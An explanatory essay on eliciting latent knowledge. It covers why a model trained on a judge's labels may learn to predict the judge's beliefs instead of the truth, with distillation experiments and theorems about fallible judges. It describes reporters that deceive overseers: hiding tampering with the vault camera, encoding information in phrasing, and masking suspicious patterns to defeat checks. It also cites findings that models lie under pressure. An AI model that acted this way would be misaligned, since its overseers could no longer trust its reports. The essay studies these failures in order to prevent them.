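# When a capable model learns to predict what its overseer believes rather than what is true

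## Predicting the judge and reporting the facts: two things a model can learn

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows about things that the person asking cannot see or check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. The AI that operates the vault's defences is built around a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. A search then picks actions whose predicted footage people would rate well. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the footage.

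Now suppose a plan ends with the diamond stolen and the camera hacked to show it still in place. The predictor had to account for the hack to predict that video, so information about the tampering is somewhere in its computation. To try to extract this information, the developers attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

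The reporter has to learn from somebody's answers, and the obvious plan is to train it only on scenes that people understand. A weak AI operates the controls, any tampering is clumsy enough to spot, and people label each scene. The developers hope a reporter that gets these scenes right will also be right about a theft that nobody could spot.

### Two reporters with the same training score

At least two different reporters would get full marks on those scenes. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. A *judge simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues called this a "human simulator". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation simulator", because whatever checks the answers need not be a person.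 Here, "judge" means any person or system that supplies the answers or scores a model learns from.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two worlds with identical footage. In one, the diamond is safe. In the other, a thief has taken it, but the footage still shows it in place. The simulator answers "yes" in both worlds because a person watching the footage would, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. Their answers differ only in the second world, which is exactly the kind of scene that the developers left out of training because nobody could label it reliably.

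So the training data cannot determine which reporter the model learns. If the labellers never make mistakes, both reporters give the same answers on every example and score equally; any labelling mistake favours the simulator. If the model learns the simulator, the search for well-rated plans would again favour tampering, because a plan that fools the people watching also gets a reassuring answer from the reporter.

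Friedl and colleagues give a more realistic example than the vault. A model learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned either to predict whether code works or to predict what the engineer would say about it. The two policies give different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The terms from 2021 are still in use, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the same pair of reporters to propose a new way to train language models.

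A model can be a simulator without wanting to look good or having something to hide. Christiano and colleagues wrote out both reporters as short programs for a toy universe, the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this universe see only how many cells are on in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they infer familiar objects from the changing counts.

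When asked for the probability that a certain object is at a certain place and time, the direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object, then adds up the probability of every history in which that pattern appears there and then. The simulator reduces each history to the counts people would see, runs the people's inference on those counts, and reports the probability they would arrive at. Neither program has a step for misleading anyone, but the simulator discards the cells and keeps only the counts, so its answer leaves out anything the counts don't show.

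Even if someone could remove a model's motives to deceive, that would not fix a judge simulator.

### True answers and honest answers

Two words that everyday speech runs together need separating here. Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it matches how things are. They call it *honest* if it is the answer the model itself considers most probable, given what it has observed. Put as a condition, for a question about some fact Y, the answer y is honest when

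P(Y = y | what the model observes) ≥ P(Y = any other value | what the model observes),

with the probabilities taken from the model's own picture of the world. Truth does not enter into it.

Their running example is a weather reporter that reads off temperature, rainfall and wind, and then has to report whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. If it reports its best guess, "sunny", the answer is honest even if the day was overcast. Conversely, suppose the vault's predictor wrongly concludes that the diamond is gone, because the theft failed for some reason it missed. If the simulator answers that the diamond is still there, its answer is true by luck but not honest.

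It is more reasonable to ask a model for honesty than for truth. No model knows everything, so nobody can demand that all its answers be true, but any model with beliefs could in principle report them. However, developers can reward true answers only where they can check them, and they can't directly observe a model's beliefs. In practice, they reward answers that the judge thinks are true and hope that this also makes the model honest.

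Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, showed that more accurate language models are not necessarily more honest. They asked each model a factual question several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. Separately, they put the model in a situation that gave it a reason to state something false. They scored accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing the statement with the belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

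But that test would probably miss a judge simulator. A model that has thoroughly learned to give the judge's answer will also give it to the neutral question, so its "belief" and its statement will match and it will score as honest.

Researchers also disagree about definitions. Ren and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if its purpose is to make somebody believe it. The simulator's "yes" about the stolen diamond may not have that purpose, so it may not be a lie. It is still dishonest under Friedl and colleagues' definition, provided that what the predictor has worked out counts as a belief of the whole system. That condition seems reasonable for the vault, where the reporter shares the predictor's computation and could have used it. It is much less clear what a large language model "really" believes, which is a good reason to look at what can be measured from the outside.

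### Distillation with the judge as teacher

A *label* is the answer attached to a training example. *Fine-tuning* means further training a model that has already learned from a large body of data, usually on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Each step makes the model more likely to output the labels. The procedure has no access to whether a label is true, so if the engineer marks broken code as correct, the model is trained to output "correct".

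*Distillation* has the same structure. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave that name to a way of compressing models in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A small network, the *student*, trains to match the answers that a *teacher*, either a large network or the average of many networks, gives on a set of examples. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines the term more broadly in its 2026 brief *Adversarial Distillation*, as one model learning to replicate another's knowledge and capabilities by training on its outputs.

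A teacher can provide its probabilities for all the possible answers, known as *soft labels*, or only the answer it chose, known as a *hard label*. Both kinds are in use today. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek passed the reasoning of its R1 model to smaller models through ordinary fine-tuning on text that R1 had written. A person who ticks "yes" or "no" under a video is also giving hard labels.

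Hinton and colleagues suggest thinking of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of how that mapping is implemented. On that view, a human labeller is also a mapping, from videos to answers, and this mapping is all of the labeller that the student is exposed to. Training on a judge's answers is then distillation with the judge as teacher, even though the judge is a person. The parallel is useful because researchers have spent a decade measuring how well students copy their teachers, and each of those experiments bears on when a model would end up simulating its judge.

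One common ingredient of distillation has to go. Students often train on a weighted sum of two errors:

training loss = α × (error against the correct labels) + (1 − α) × (error against the teacher's outputs)

Hinton and colleagues found that putting a small weight, α, on the correct labels helps, since a small student cannot match its teacher exactly and does better when its errors lean toward the right answer. A model learning from a judge usually has only the judge's answers as labels, so α is zero. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) also set α to zero in the main experiments of *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, to isolate how well the student copies its teacher, so their results apply to this case more readily than most distillation results.

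The analogy is weakest on which party is stronger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as training a less capable model on a stronger one's outputs, and notes that AI companies routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own models. The student is then meant to copy the teacher, and any departure probably makes the student worse. In the vault, the student has information the teacher lacks, so faithful copying is the failure. A small student may also depart from a large teacher because it lacks the capacity to copy it, but that can't explain departures by a student larger than its teacher.

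In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had small models label data for much larger ones. This makes the supervisor weaker than the model, as a human overseer may be, but the setup still differs from human oversight. A large language model has had little chance to learn the habits of a small network, but it has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so a human judge may be far easier for it to imitate.

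### Measuring how much a student copies

*Accuracy* is the share of questions that the student gets right. *Agreement* is the share on which it gives the same answer as the judge, right or wrong. Stanton and colleagues keep agreement strictly separate from accuracy and use it as one measure of *fidelity*, which is how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's. *Agreement on mistakes* is the share of the judge's wrong answers that the student repeats. It is the closest of the three measures to the vault problem, because the two reporters differ only where the judge is fooled.

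Burns and colleagues added a fourth measure for students stronger than their judge. They fine-tune the strong model a second time, on correct labels, and call the accuracy it reaches the *strong ceiling*. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is then

PGR = (student's accuracy − judge's accuracy) / (strong ceiling − judge's accuracy)

The measure is 0 if the student does no better than its judge and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still use it.

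Suppose a judge gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the strong ceiling is 90. After training on the judge's answers, a student repeats 66 of the 70 right answers and 16 of the 30 wrong ones (53%). Each question has only two possible answers, so the student is right on the other 14 questions the judge got wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 66 + 14 = 80, and its agreement with the judge is 66 + 16 = 82. Its PGR is (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.5.

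| Student | Judge's right answers repeated (of 70) | Judge's wrong answers repeated (of 30) | Accuracy | Agreement | Agreement on mistakes | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 70 | 30 | 70 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| Student in the example | 66 | 16 | 80 | 82 | 53% | 0.5 |
| Equally accurate, copies less | 60 | 10 | 80 | 70 | 33% | 0.5 |
| Sloppy copy | 63 | 27 | 66 | 90 | 90% | −0.2 |

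A model that copies its judge perfectly can't be more accurate than the judge. Stanton and colleagues make the same point about students that outperform a teacher with the same architecture, which they do only because they fail to copy it exactly. But the sloppy copy in the last row, which departs from the judge at random on one question in ten, is less accurate than the judge. The two middle rows have the same accuracy and the same PGR, yet one repeats 16 of the judge's mistakes and the other repeats 10. A report that gives only PGR therefore omits the number of repeated mistakes, which matters most for the vault.

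All of these measures except plain agreement require knowing the correct answers. Burns and colleagues had those answers and withheld them from the student, but nobody has them in the vault example.

High agreement can also arise without copying. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two unrelated models, each 90% accurate, will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, because both are usually right. In the example above, a student with 80% accuracy and no connection to the judge would agree with it on about 62 questions (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62) and share about 6 of its 30 mistakes. The actual student agrees on 82 and shares 16. An older measure that Goel and colleagues build on divides the excess over chance agreement by the largest excess possible. Here that gives (0.82 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about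 0.53, where 0 would mean no more agreement than chance.

Even if a student shares more mistakes with the judge than chance would predict, this doesn't prove it has learned to predict the judge, because questions that are hard for the judge tend to be hard for the student too. An honest student would share some of those mistakes without having learned anything about the judge. Stanton and colleagues control for this by training a second student in the same way on an independent teacher. If the second student agrees with the original teacher as often as the first does, the agreement comes from both students being good at the task, and the first has learned nothing specific to its own teacher.

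## Why training on a judge's answers rewards predicting the judge

Training can push a student to copy its judge because of the formula used to score the student. Agreement on mistakes can reveal this copying, but not its cause.

### The best possible guess at a label

Most classifiers and language models are trained to minimize *cross-entropy*. The student gives each possible answer a probability, and its loss on a question is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's label, measured in *nats*. The loss is 0.105 nats if the student gave that label a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 nats if it gave a probability of 0.1.

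Take a yes-or-no question, and let p be the probability that the judge labels it "yes", given everything the student can see. If the student puts a probability of q on "yes", its average loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is zero where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which happens only at q = p. The curve bends upward, so that point is the minimum. With any number of possible answers, the average loss splits in two:

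average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p), the *entropy*, measures how unpredictable the judge's label remains once the student has seen the question, and no student can reduce it. KL(p ‖ q), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the judge's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match.

So the student with the lowest possible loss outputs the probability of the judge's label given the input. The correct answer is not in the formula, so knowing it helps only in predicting the judge's label. It usually helps a lot, since most judges are right most of the time.

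Cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities it actually holds. This rewards honesty about the world when forecasts are scored against actual outcomes, such as the weather, but when they are scored against a judge's labels, it rewards honest probabilities about what the judge will write. Friedl and colleagues add that scoring rules work by rewarding each forecast, whereas people want a deployed model to answer honestly when it gets no reward.

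### What the judge's mistakes are worth

Now let the judge be wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, equally often in each direction. If the mistakes are random, nothing in the question gives them away. The best anyone can do is to put 0.9 on the true answer, for an average loss of

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325 nats per question.

A perfect simulator of the judge does no better than a student that knows the truth and the judge's error rate. The student needs the error rate because its average loss rises to 0.470 if it assigns a probability of 0.99 to the true answer.

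A student can learn to predict mistakes that follow a rule. Suppose an engineer who labels code has one wrong belief, about which way the programming language rounds when it divides negative numbers. This belief matters in one snippet out of ten, and in those snippets the engineer marks working code as broken and broken code as working. A student that knows only which code works still has a loss of 0.325, because it can't tell which labels will be wrong. A student that also knows about the wrong belief can predict every label with certainty, so its loss is zero.

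In one intermediate case, the judge is wrong 40% of the time on a recognisable quarter of the questions and never on the rest, so its overall error rate is again 10%.

| How the mistakes arise | Loss knowing only the truth and the overall error rate | Loss knowing the pattern too | The informed student's top answer where the judge errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.325 | 0.325 (there is no pattern) | The truth |
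| On 40% of a recognisable quarter | 0.325 | 0.168 | The truth |
| On all of a recognisable tenth | 0.325 | 0 | The judge's answer |

In the middle row, the student gains by learning where the judge is unreliable, but its most probable answer is still the true one, except where the judge is wrong more than half the time.

Knowing the engineer's rule shortens the encoding of 10,000 labels by about 3,250 nats, or 4,700 bits. One way to decide whether a rule is worth learning is to add its length to the length of everything it leaves unexplained, and pick whatever gives the smallest total. By that standard, the engineer's rule is worth learning if it takes fewer than 4,700 bits to encode, or about 590 characters of plain text. That is ample for an instruction to reverse the answer wherever a negative number gets divided and the rounding matters, and a model that already understands code would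 need less.

Each label saves 0.325 nats, or 0.469 bits, so a rule that takes K bits to describe saves more bits than it uses after about K/0.469 labels. That is about 210 labels for a 100-bit rule and over two million for a million-bit model of the engineer's whole way of thinking. The simplest thing to learn may therefore be the truth plus a short list of exceptions, rather than a simulation of the judge from scratch.

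This argument describes the optimum, which real students often fall short of, but it gives a rough idea of how clean the labels need to be. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, training can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. At exactly that rate, a rule that predicted the mistakes would save only about 15 bits over the whole dataset, and almost no rule can be described in so few bits.

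They also suggest a more forgiving loss, which penalises an answer only if a person finds it unambiguously worse than some alternative. This would stop the loss from rewarding a reporter for matching arbitrary details of how people answer, but it would not help where people are confident and wrong.

### Whether a strong student contains its judge

In Bayesian terms, the bit count measures the evidence for "the labels are true except where this rule applies" over "the labels are true, with 10% random errors". If the rule is right, 10,000 labels multiply the odds in its favour by about 2 to the power 4,700. A learner that starts with odds of 2 to the power K against the rule will favour it once the labels supply more than K bits.

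This assumes that the right rule is among the hypotheses the student can consider. A student may be unable to represent a judge even if it is stronger than the judge and has all of the judge's ideas.

Suppose a weak judge is torn between two theories of a coin, that it always lands heads and that it always lands tails, and gives each theory 50%. Someone draws labels one at a time from the judge's prediction and gets a mixture such as heads, tails, tails, heads. A stronger student may have both theories, and thousands of others, without having "each flip is random", which is the one that fits. (The sampling matters here. If the judge updated on its own earlier labels, it would settle on one theory after the first flip, and the student could copy it easily.)

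The student may need to be much stronger than the judge to guarantee that it can imitate the judge, just as emulating an old games console takes far more processing power than the console had. Below that level, a student can outperform the judge because it is unable to copy it. Similarly, someone who considers only grammatical sentences can learn the right material from a textbook full of typos, because no grammatical sentence predicts the typos and so the reader ignores them.

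That protection is likely to fail eventually. A bigger student can represent more of the judge's habits, and more labels provide more evidence of those habits. Giving each label half weight only delays the failure, because the total evidence still grows without limit as labels are added.

A more robust fix is to shrink the weights so that their total never exceeds a cap. With a cap equivalent to 1,000 full labels, the division rule could gain at most about 469 bits, however many labels the judge produced, so a rule longer than that would never win. But the cap also limits what the student can learn from the judge's correct labels, and someone has to choose it without knowing how long the harmful rules are.

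### Two theorems about fallible judges

Friedl and colleagues proved a version of the argument that does not depend on cross-entropy. They represent the training environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others. One variable is the judge, which sees part of the environment and forms a best guess. The model gets a reward of 1 for matching that guess and 0 otherwise.

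Their theorems concern *robustly capable* agents, which earn the highest possible expected reward however the environment changes. In their weather example, the wind gauge jams, so every report reads "no wind". If a second station checks the answers, a robustly capable model that has information about the fault stops repeating the report and works out the wind from temperature and rainfall. If the jammed report were the only check, the same model would answer "no wind" while estimating that it was windy.

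A judge makes a *learnable mistake* when, given what the model can see,

the judge's most probable answer ≠ the most probable true answer.

The engineer's wrong belief about division meets this condition, but random errors at a rate of 10% and the middle row of the table above don't.

By Theorem 5.1, if the judge makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the judge. When the answer most likely to be true differs from the one the judge most likely believes, the judge's answer gets more reward, so an optimal agent gives it. An agent that capable has also learned an accurate picture of its environment, so it is not giving the answer it considers most likely to be true.

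Theorem 5.2 covers a judge that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such as an engineer who misses only subtle bugs, none of which appear in training. The proof compares two reward functions, one for the most probable true answer and one for the judge's answer. They favour the same behaviour in training but different behaviour on new cases where the judge would be wrong. If the training method doesn't favour any one agent over others that do equally well in training, it may produce the simulator.

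The paper also shows that if an agent is capable enough and sees enough to work out the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding truth therefore rewards honesty, often even when the agent lacks information. Friedl and colleagues imagine a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. After the match, an infallible video review checks the referee's calls. The referee does best by following the linesmen, which is honest even when they are wrong. But if the review had a blind spot that the referee knew about, the referee would do better by calling whatever the review would show.

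### What the theorems assume

The interpretation of Theorem 5.1 depends on what "robustly capable" means, because no real model behaves optimally under every possible change. If the term means matching the judge everywhere, including in situations absent from training, then the agent is close to being a judge simulator by definition. The formal version in the appendix requires optimal behaviour only in training, but its proof shows only that the agent gives the judge's wrong answer where the judge makes a learnable mistake. A student that had learned the truth plus one exception for negative division would do this too, and it could still report a stolen diamond correctly.

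The proof shows that if the student can learn to predict the judge's mistakes, some dishonest answers are optimal. Whether the dishonesty spreads to new situations depends on how the student has learned to predict those mistakes.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues consider a mismatch between the two descriptions a central difficulty, since a predictor may have no variable that corresponds to "diamond". Assuming shared variables makes the problem easier, so an impossibility result that holds even then is, if anything, more worrying. But the theorems can't describe a model whose concepts differ from ours.

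Theorem 5.1 also requires that the model's answers affect nothing except its reward. The vault doesn't meet this condition, because the search uses the model's answers to choose plans.

Theorem 5.2 depends almost entirely on the assumption that the training method is indifferent. By the paper's definition, a method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. The theorem is therefore close to the claim that developers who can't tell which agent they will get may get the bad one. It doesn't establish how likely that is, and the same reasoning applies to any two goals that training fails to separate.

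This argument rules out any guarantee based only on good behaviour in training, but it doesn't apply to a method that favours honest agents for some other reason, such as how they compute their answers.

### Which reporter is simpler or faster

With flawless labels, an AI's choice between the two reporters is probably not random, because training methods favour some solutions over others and developers can add a *regulariser*, an extra term in the loss that penalises a feature they don't want. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that the AI would choose for "inscrutable AI reasons" or just flip a coin.

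Complexity is an obvious feature to penalise. The simulator has to contain the judge's whole picture of the world and a way of reasoning with it. The translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones, and developers could make that mapping smaller by training a separate reporter for each question.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator's size depends on the judge and stays fixed, while the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms or fields, the entry for "how many people are in the room?" is very long. In their Game of Life example, the translator has to store the full pattern of cells for each object. The storage needed grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the rules people use for the object's behaviour grow more slowly.

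The simulator may be even easier to learn if the predictor already models people in order to predict what they do, because the reporter could reuse that model. Christiano and colleagues set this possibility aside because training can favor a simulator even without such reuse, but it seems the more pressing concern for language models trained on human writing.

Favoring methods that use less computing time gives the translator a better chance, because it can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to run the judge's reasoning afresh for each question. But the lookup would be slow if the predictor were huge, and reasoning within the judge's simpler picture might be quick.

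But some inferences are very hard even in a simple model of the world, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form. If the training questions included enough problems that were hard for the simulator but already solved by the predictor, answering honestly might be faster than simulating the judge. Christiano and colleagues thought this idea was more promising than their others, though they had no way to build such a dataset.

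A related penalty would discourage reporters from using results that appear late in the predictor's computation. The diamond's fate comes before the footage of it, so the translator should be able to answer earlier. But a careful robber might disable the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is disabled, what people will believe is settled but the diamond's fate is not, so the simulator can answer first.

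Another idea was to look for inconsistencies across many answers. Suppose some plans share an odd feature, such as repeatedly reading one memory location. The predictor correctly estimates that 49% of these plans disable the camera and 1% protect the diamond. People think the feature is insignificant and consider tampering and successful protection equally unlikely. The footage looks fine about half the time, and whenever it does, people consider the two explanations equally likely.

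The simulator therefore reports tampering in 25% of cases and a successful defence in 25%, but both together in only 0.5%, compared with about 6% if the two were unrelated. The translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defence in 1%, and both in 0.5%, which is about the rate expected if the two were unrelated. A penalty for suspicious correlations would therefore favour the translator. A simulator could learn to adjust its answers to hide the pattern, but this takes extra computation, and Christiano and colleagues called their own argument that the extra computation would be manageable "very far from watertight".

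### The ELK prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose better methods. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Even one very unlikely case in which training would still produce the simulator counted against a method. Prize-winning proposals had got past the counterexamples published up to then, but did not necessarily work.

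One popular idea was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, because the simulator's answers depend only on what people would see.

A bad reporter can satisfy this by using the predictor's state as a random seed. It works out which situations a person would consider possible after seeing the footage, uses the seed to pick one, and describes it. Its answers now vary with the state of the world, but nobody can learn that state from them. This random choice adds very little to the simulator's size, so the translator may still be larger.

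| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI guess the predictor's internal state | Facts about the world should be useful to it | The reporter encodes the information in its phrasing, or in answers that people can't check |
| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | The simulator's answer flips as soon as a theft becomes too quick to see | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change |
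| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | Compression may discard what the reporter needs to guess people's beliefs | The most compact summary may be the judge's own picture of events |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually larger predictors | An honest reporter needs only small updates to stay honest | A predictor may add an entirely new way of modelling the world, for which a simulator is the cheaper addition |
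| Train on increasingly careful judges | The trend should lead toward the truth | The reporter may simulate a judge slightly better than any in the data, who can still be fooled |

Abram Demski's entry used the reporter to run experiments on the predictor. A person asks what would follow if, for example, the diamond had been missing. The method makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer that it was missing, reruns the later computation, and checks whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. A translator should pass because its answers depend on the variables that cause the later events.

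The counterexample is a reporter that checks one small part of the predictor for signs of interference. If it finds none, it simulates the judge as usual. Otherwise, it treats the change as a coded message about the imaginary scenario and gives the answers a person would expect in that scenario. Changing this one signal takes less editing than making a realistic change to the predictor, so the method would always use the smaller change.

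Many of these counterexamples combine a simulator with a trick that adds little complexity or computation, so they work as long as the simulator starts out much simpler and faster than the translator. As worst-case arguments, they seem sound to me only if that condition holds, and whether it holds in actual models is an empirical question. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites experiments that recovered truth-related information from language models by finding a single direction in their internal activity. If that holds up for hard questions, the translator may need only a short dictionary, though the judge's opinion may be just as easy to find.

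### Reporters that reason for themselves

The judge simulator is one example of a wider class of failures. Another reporter could answer by reasoning from the footage itself, without modeling what any person thinks. If it learned to reason this way from questions people can answer, it might get all of them right and still fail on harder ones, because training never required more. On this view, both reporters fail because they don't read the predictor.

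Christiano and colleagues describe a similar case in which the labels come from a person who secretly operates the vault and tries to fool an observer. Of a hundred software flaws that people could think of, the operator exploits number 9, while the observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90. The observer misses the flaw but the operator's label is correct, so a reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer.

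But a reporter that checks all hundred flaws answers correctly without using the predictor's knowledge of the theft. It would do as well as the translator throughout training, then miss an attack based on a property of transistors unknown to people, even though the predictor had accounted for the attack.

This diagnosis fits the vault better than it fits a language model. The vault has a separate predictor, which the reporter can read or ignore. In a language model, the same network holds the knowledge and writes the answers, so reasoning for itself could mean using everything it knows. The failure would then be that it reasons only as well as its judge when it could do better. Whether that happens depends on what the network could do before it was trained on the judge's labels.

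## How closely student models copy their teachers

A student with the lowest possible loss reproduces its judge's answers exactly, including the mistakes. Real students may fall well short of that. For years, distillation researchers mostly reported how accurate their students were rather than how closely they matched their teachers. In 2021, Stanton and colleagues measured how closely students matched their teachers, using image classifiers that are very small by today's standards. Some students copied their teachers almost perfectly, but most copied them far less closely than the name "knowledge distillation" suggests.

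### An easy case and a hard one

The easy case used LeNet-5, a very small network, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The teacher trained on only 200 digits and classified 84% to 86% of new digits correctly. A student with the same design then trained on the teacher's answers to 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 other images of handwritten characters. With enough examples, the student gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99% of test digits. Since the teacher was wrong on at least 14% of them, the student must have repeated more than 90% of the teacher's mistakes.

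The hard case was CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Teacher and student were both 56-layer ResNets. Stanton and colleagues added artificial photographs made by another network to give the student more of the teacher's answers to learn from. As they added more of these, the student agreed with the teacher more often on new photographs, but agreement stayed below 80%. The student also became less accurate as it copied more closely.

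The student copied its teacher somewhat more closely when the teacher was an average of five ResNet-56 networks. The researchers tried many ways of varying the student's training images. The best, which blended pairs of photographs, reached 86% agreement, while ordinary crops and flips reached 84.5%. Both results used softened teacher probabilities, which the next section explains.

### Students of an unrelated teacher

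Even 86% may overstate how much the student took from its teacher, because good classifiers often agree just by being right.

To test how much of a student's agreement with its teacher was specific to that teacher, Stanton and colleagues trained a second student on an unrelated teacher. If, for example, the first student agreed with the original teacher on 86% of photographs and the second student agreed with it on 83%, only three percentage points would reflect anything peculiar to that teacher. In the actual experiments, the students of unrelated teachers often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

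This is good evidence that the students picked up little of what distinguished one teacher from another, but weaker evidence that they avoided their teachers' mistakes. Two teachers with the same design and similar training data will share many mistakes, and the comparison won't reveal them if both students learn them. Mistakes that nearly every human judge would make are just as harmful for the vault as one person's quirks.

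Cases where two teachers disagree allow a more pointed comparison. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) examined such cases in particle physics, where classifiers separate interesting jets (sprays of particles produced by collisions) from background jets. Teachers passed some of their own mistakes to their students. When one teacher wrongly accepted a background jet and another rejected it, a student trained by the first teacher was more likely to accept the jet than a student trained by the second.

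Distillation also brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 teacher–student pairs, cutting the divergence by more than half on average. It removed many more mistakes than it added, so the students improved overall despite inheriting some of the teacher's mistakes. But on some jets, a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, and there distillation pulled students toward the teacher's mistakes. Average performance can therefore improve even when distillation makes students worse on the cases where they would have done better without a teacher.

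### Why the copying falls short

Small size can't be the main reason the students failed to copy their teachers, since the ResNet-56 student had the same design as its teacher and could have matched it exactly by having the same weights. When Stanton and colleagues tried students about twice as deep as the networks that made up their teacher, agreement rose by only two or three percentage points. Networks of another type, called VGG, fell short too, with agreement at or below 85%, and so did students on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and on film reviews.

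The many ways of varying the images made only modest differences, and adding random noise or unrelated pictures made the student worse on every measure. These results give little support to the idea that the student had seen too few of the teacher's answers, or the wrong ones.

The researchers also tested whether students copied imperfectly because they learned from photographs the teacher had already trained on, where its answers may be unrepresentative. They split CIFAR-100 in half and trained the teacher on one half. Students that learned from its answers to the unseen half copied it more closely than students that learned from the familiar half, but they were less accurate. The best agreement with the teacher was still only around 85%.

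The remaining explanation was that training failed to find the parameters that would make the student copy its teacher. If so, the student should disagree with its teacher even on its training examples, and it did. With 50,000 artificial photographs added, the ResNet-56 student matched a teacher with the same architecture on 95% of the student's training images. When the researchers combined rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, agreement fell to 60%. This combination still led to better agreement on new photographs than some methods that students could fit more easily. More varied examples reveal more about how the teacher behaves, but they are also harder to fit.

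To study this failure, Stanton and colleagues switched to a smaller network, ResNet-20, and replaced one type of layer so that a student with the teacher's weights would always give the same answers as the teacher. After 300 passes through the training data, the student agreed with its teacher on 78.95% of the training images. After 5,000 passes, far more than usual, it reached 83.3%. Only about two points of that gain came after the first 1,000 passes, and switching to the Adam optimiser made the match worse.

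They then gave the student a head start by mixing the teacher's final weights with random ones:

starting weights = λ × (teacher's weights) + (1 − λ) × (random weights).

When λ was 0.25 or lower, the student matched the teacher poorly, but at λ = 0.375 their agreement was nearly 100%. A perfect copy was always possible, but a student that started too far from it settled on a different and worse solution. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its own training made no difference, with agreement on new images at about 77% either way.

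So these students departed from their teachers because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, couldn't find the solution with the lowest loss. The previous section's arguments about optimal students therefore don't describe them well. This optimisation failure is a fragile protection against judge simulation, since a better optimiser or a closer starting point could remove it. A language model that learns from human labels has already been trained on a great deal of human writing, so it doesn't start from random weights. Nobody knows whether this pretraining acts like the 37.5% head start, but it would be unwise to rely on optimisation failing in the same way.

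### How a student can beat an identical teacher

On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-56 student was more accurate than its teacher when it had few extra photographs to learn from. It could do this only because its copy was imperfect. The difference between their accuracies is

student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy = (share of questions only the student gets right) − (share only the teacher gets right).

A student model is more accurate than its teacher only if it corrects more of the teacher's errors than it introduces. It loses this advantage once it copies the teacher more closely.

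The relation reverses, and closer copying goes with higher accuracy, when the teacher is much better than the student would have been on its own. For example, an average of three ResNet-56 networks is more accurate than a single one. When a student changes an answer to match such a teacher, it usually replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and in Stanton and colleagues' experiment the student's accuracy rose slightly as agreement rose. Even then, the students that copied best weren't always the most accurate. As the number of networks in the average grew to 12, agreement kept rising, but the student's accuracy barely improved beyond four networks.

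Whether copying helps a student model depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could otherwise do. When a model is more capable than its human judge, copying the judge may not help.

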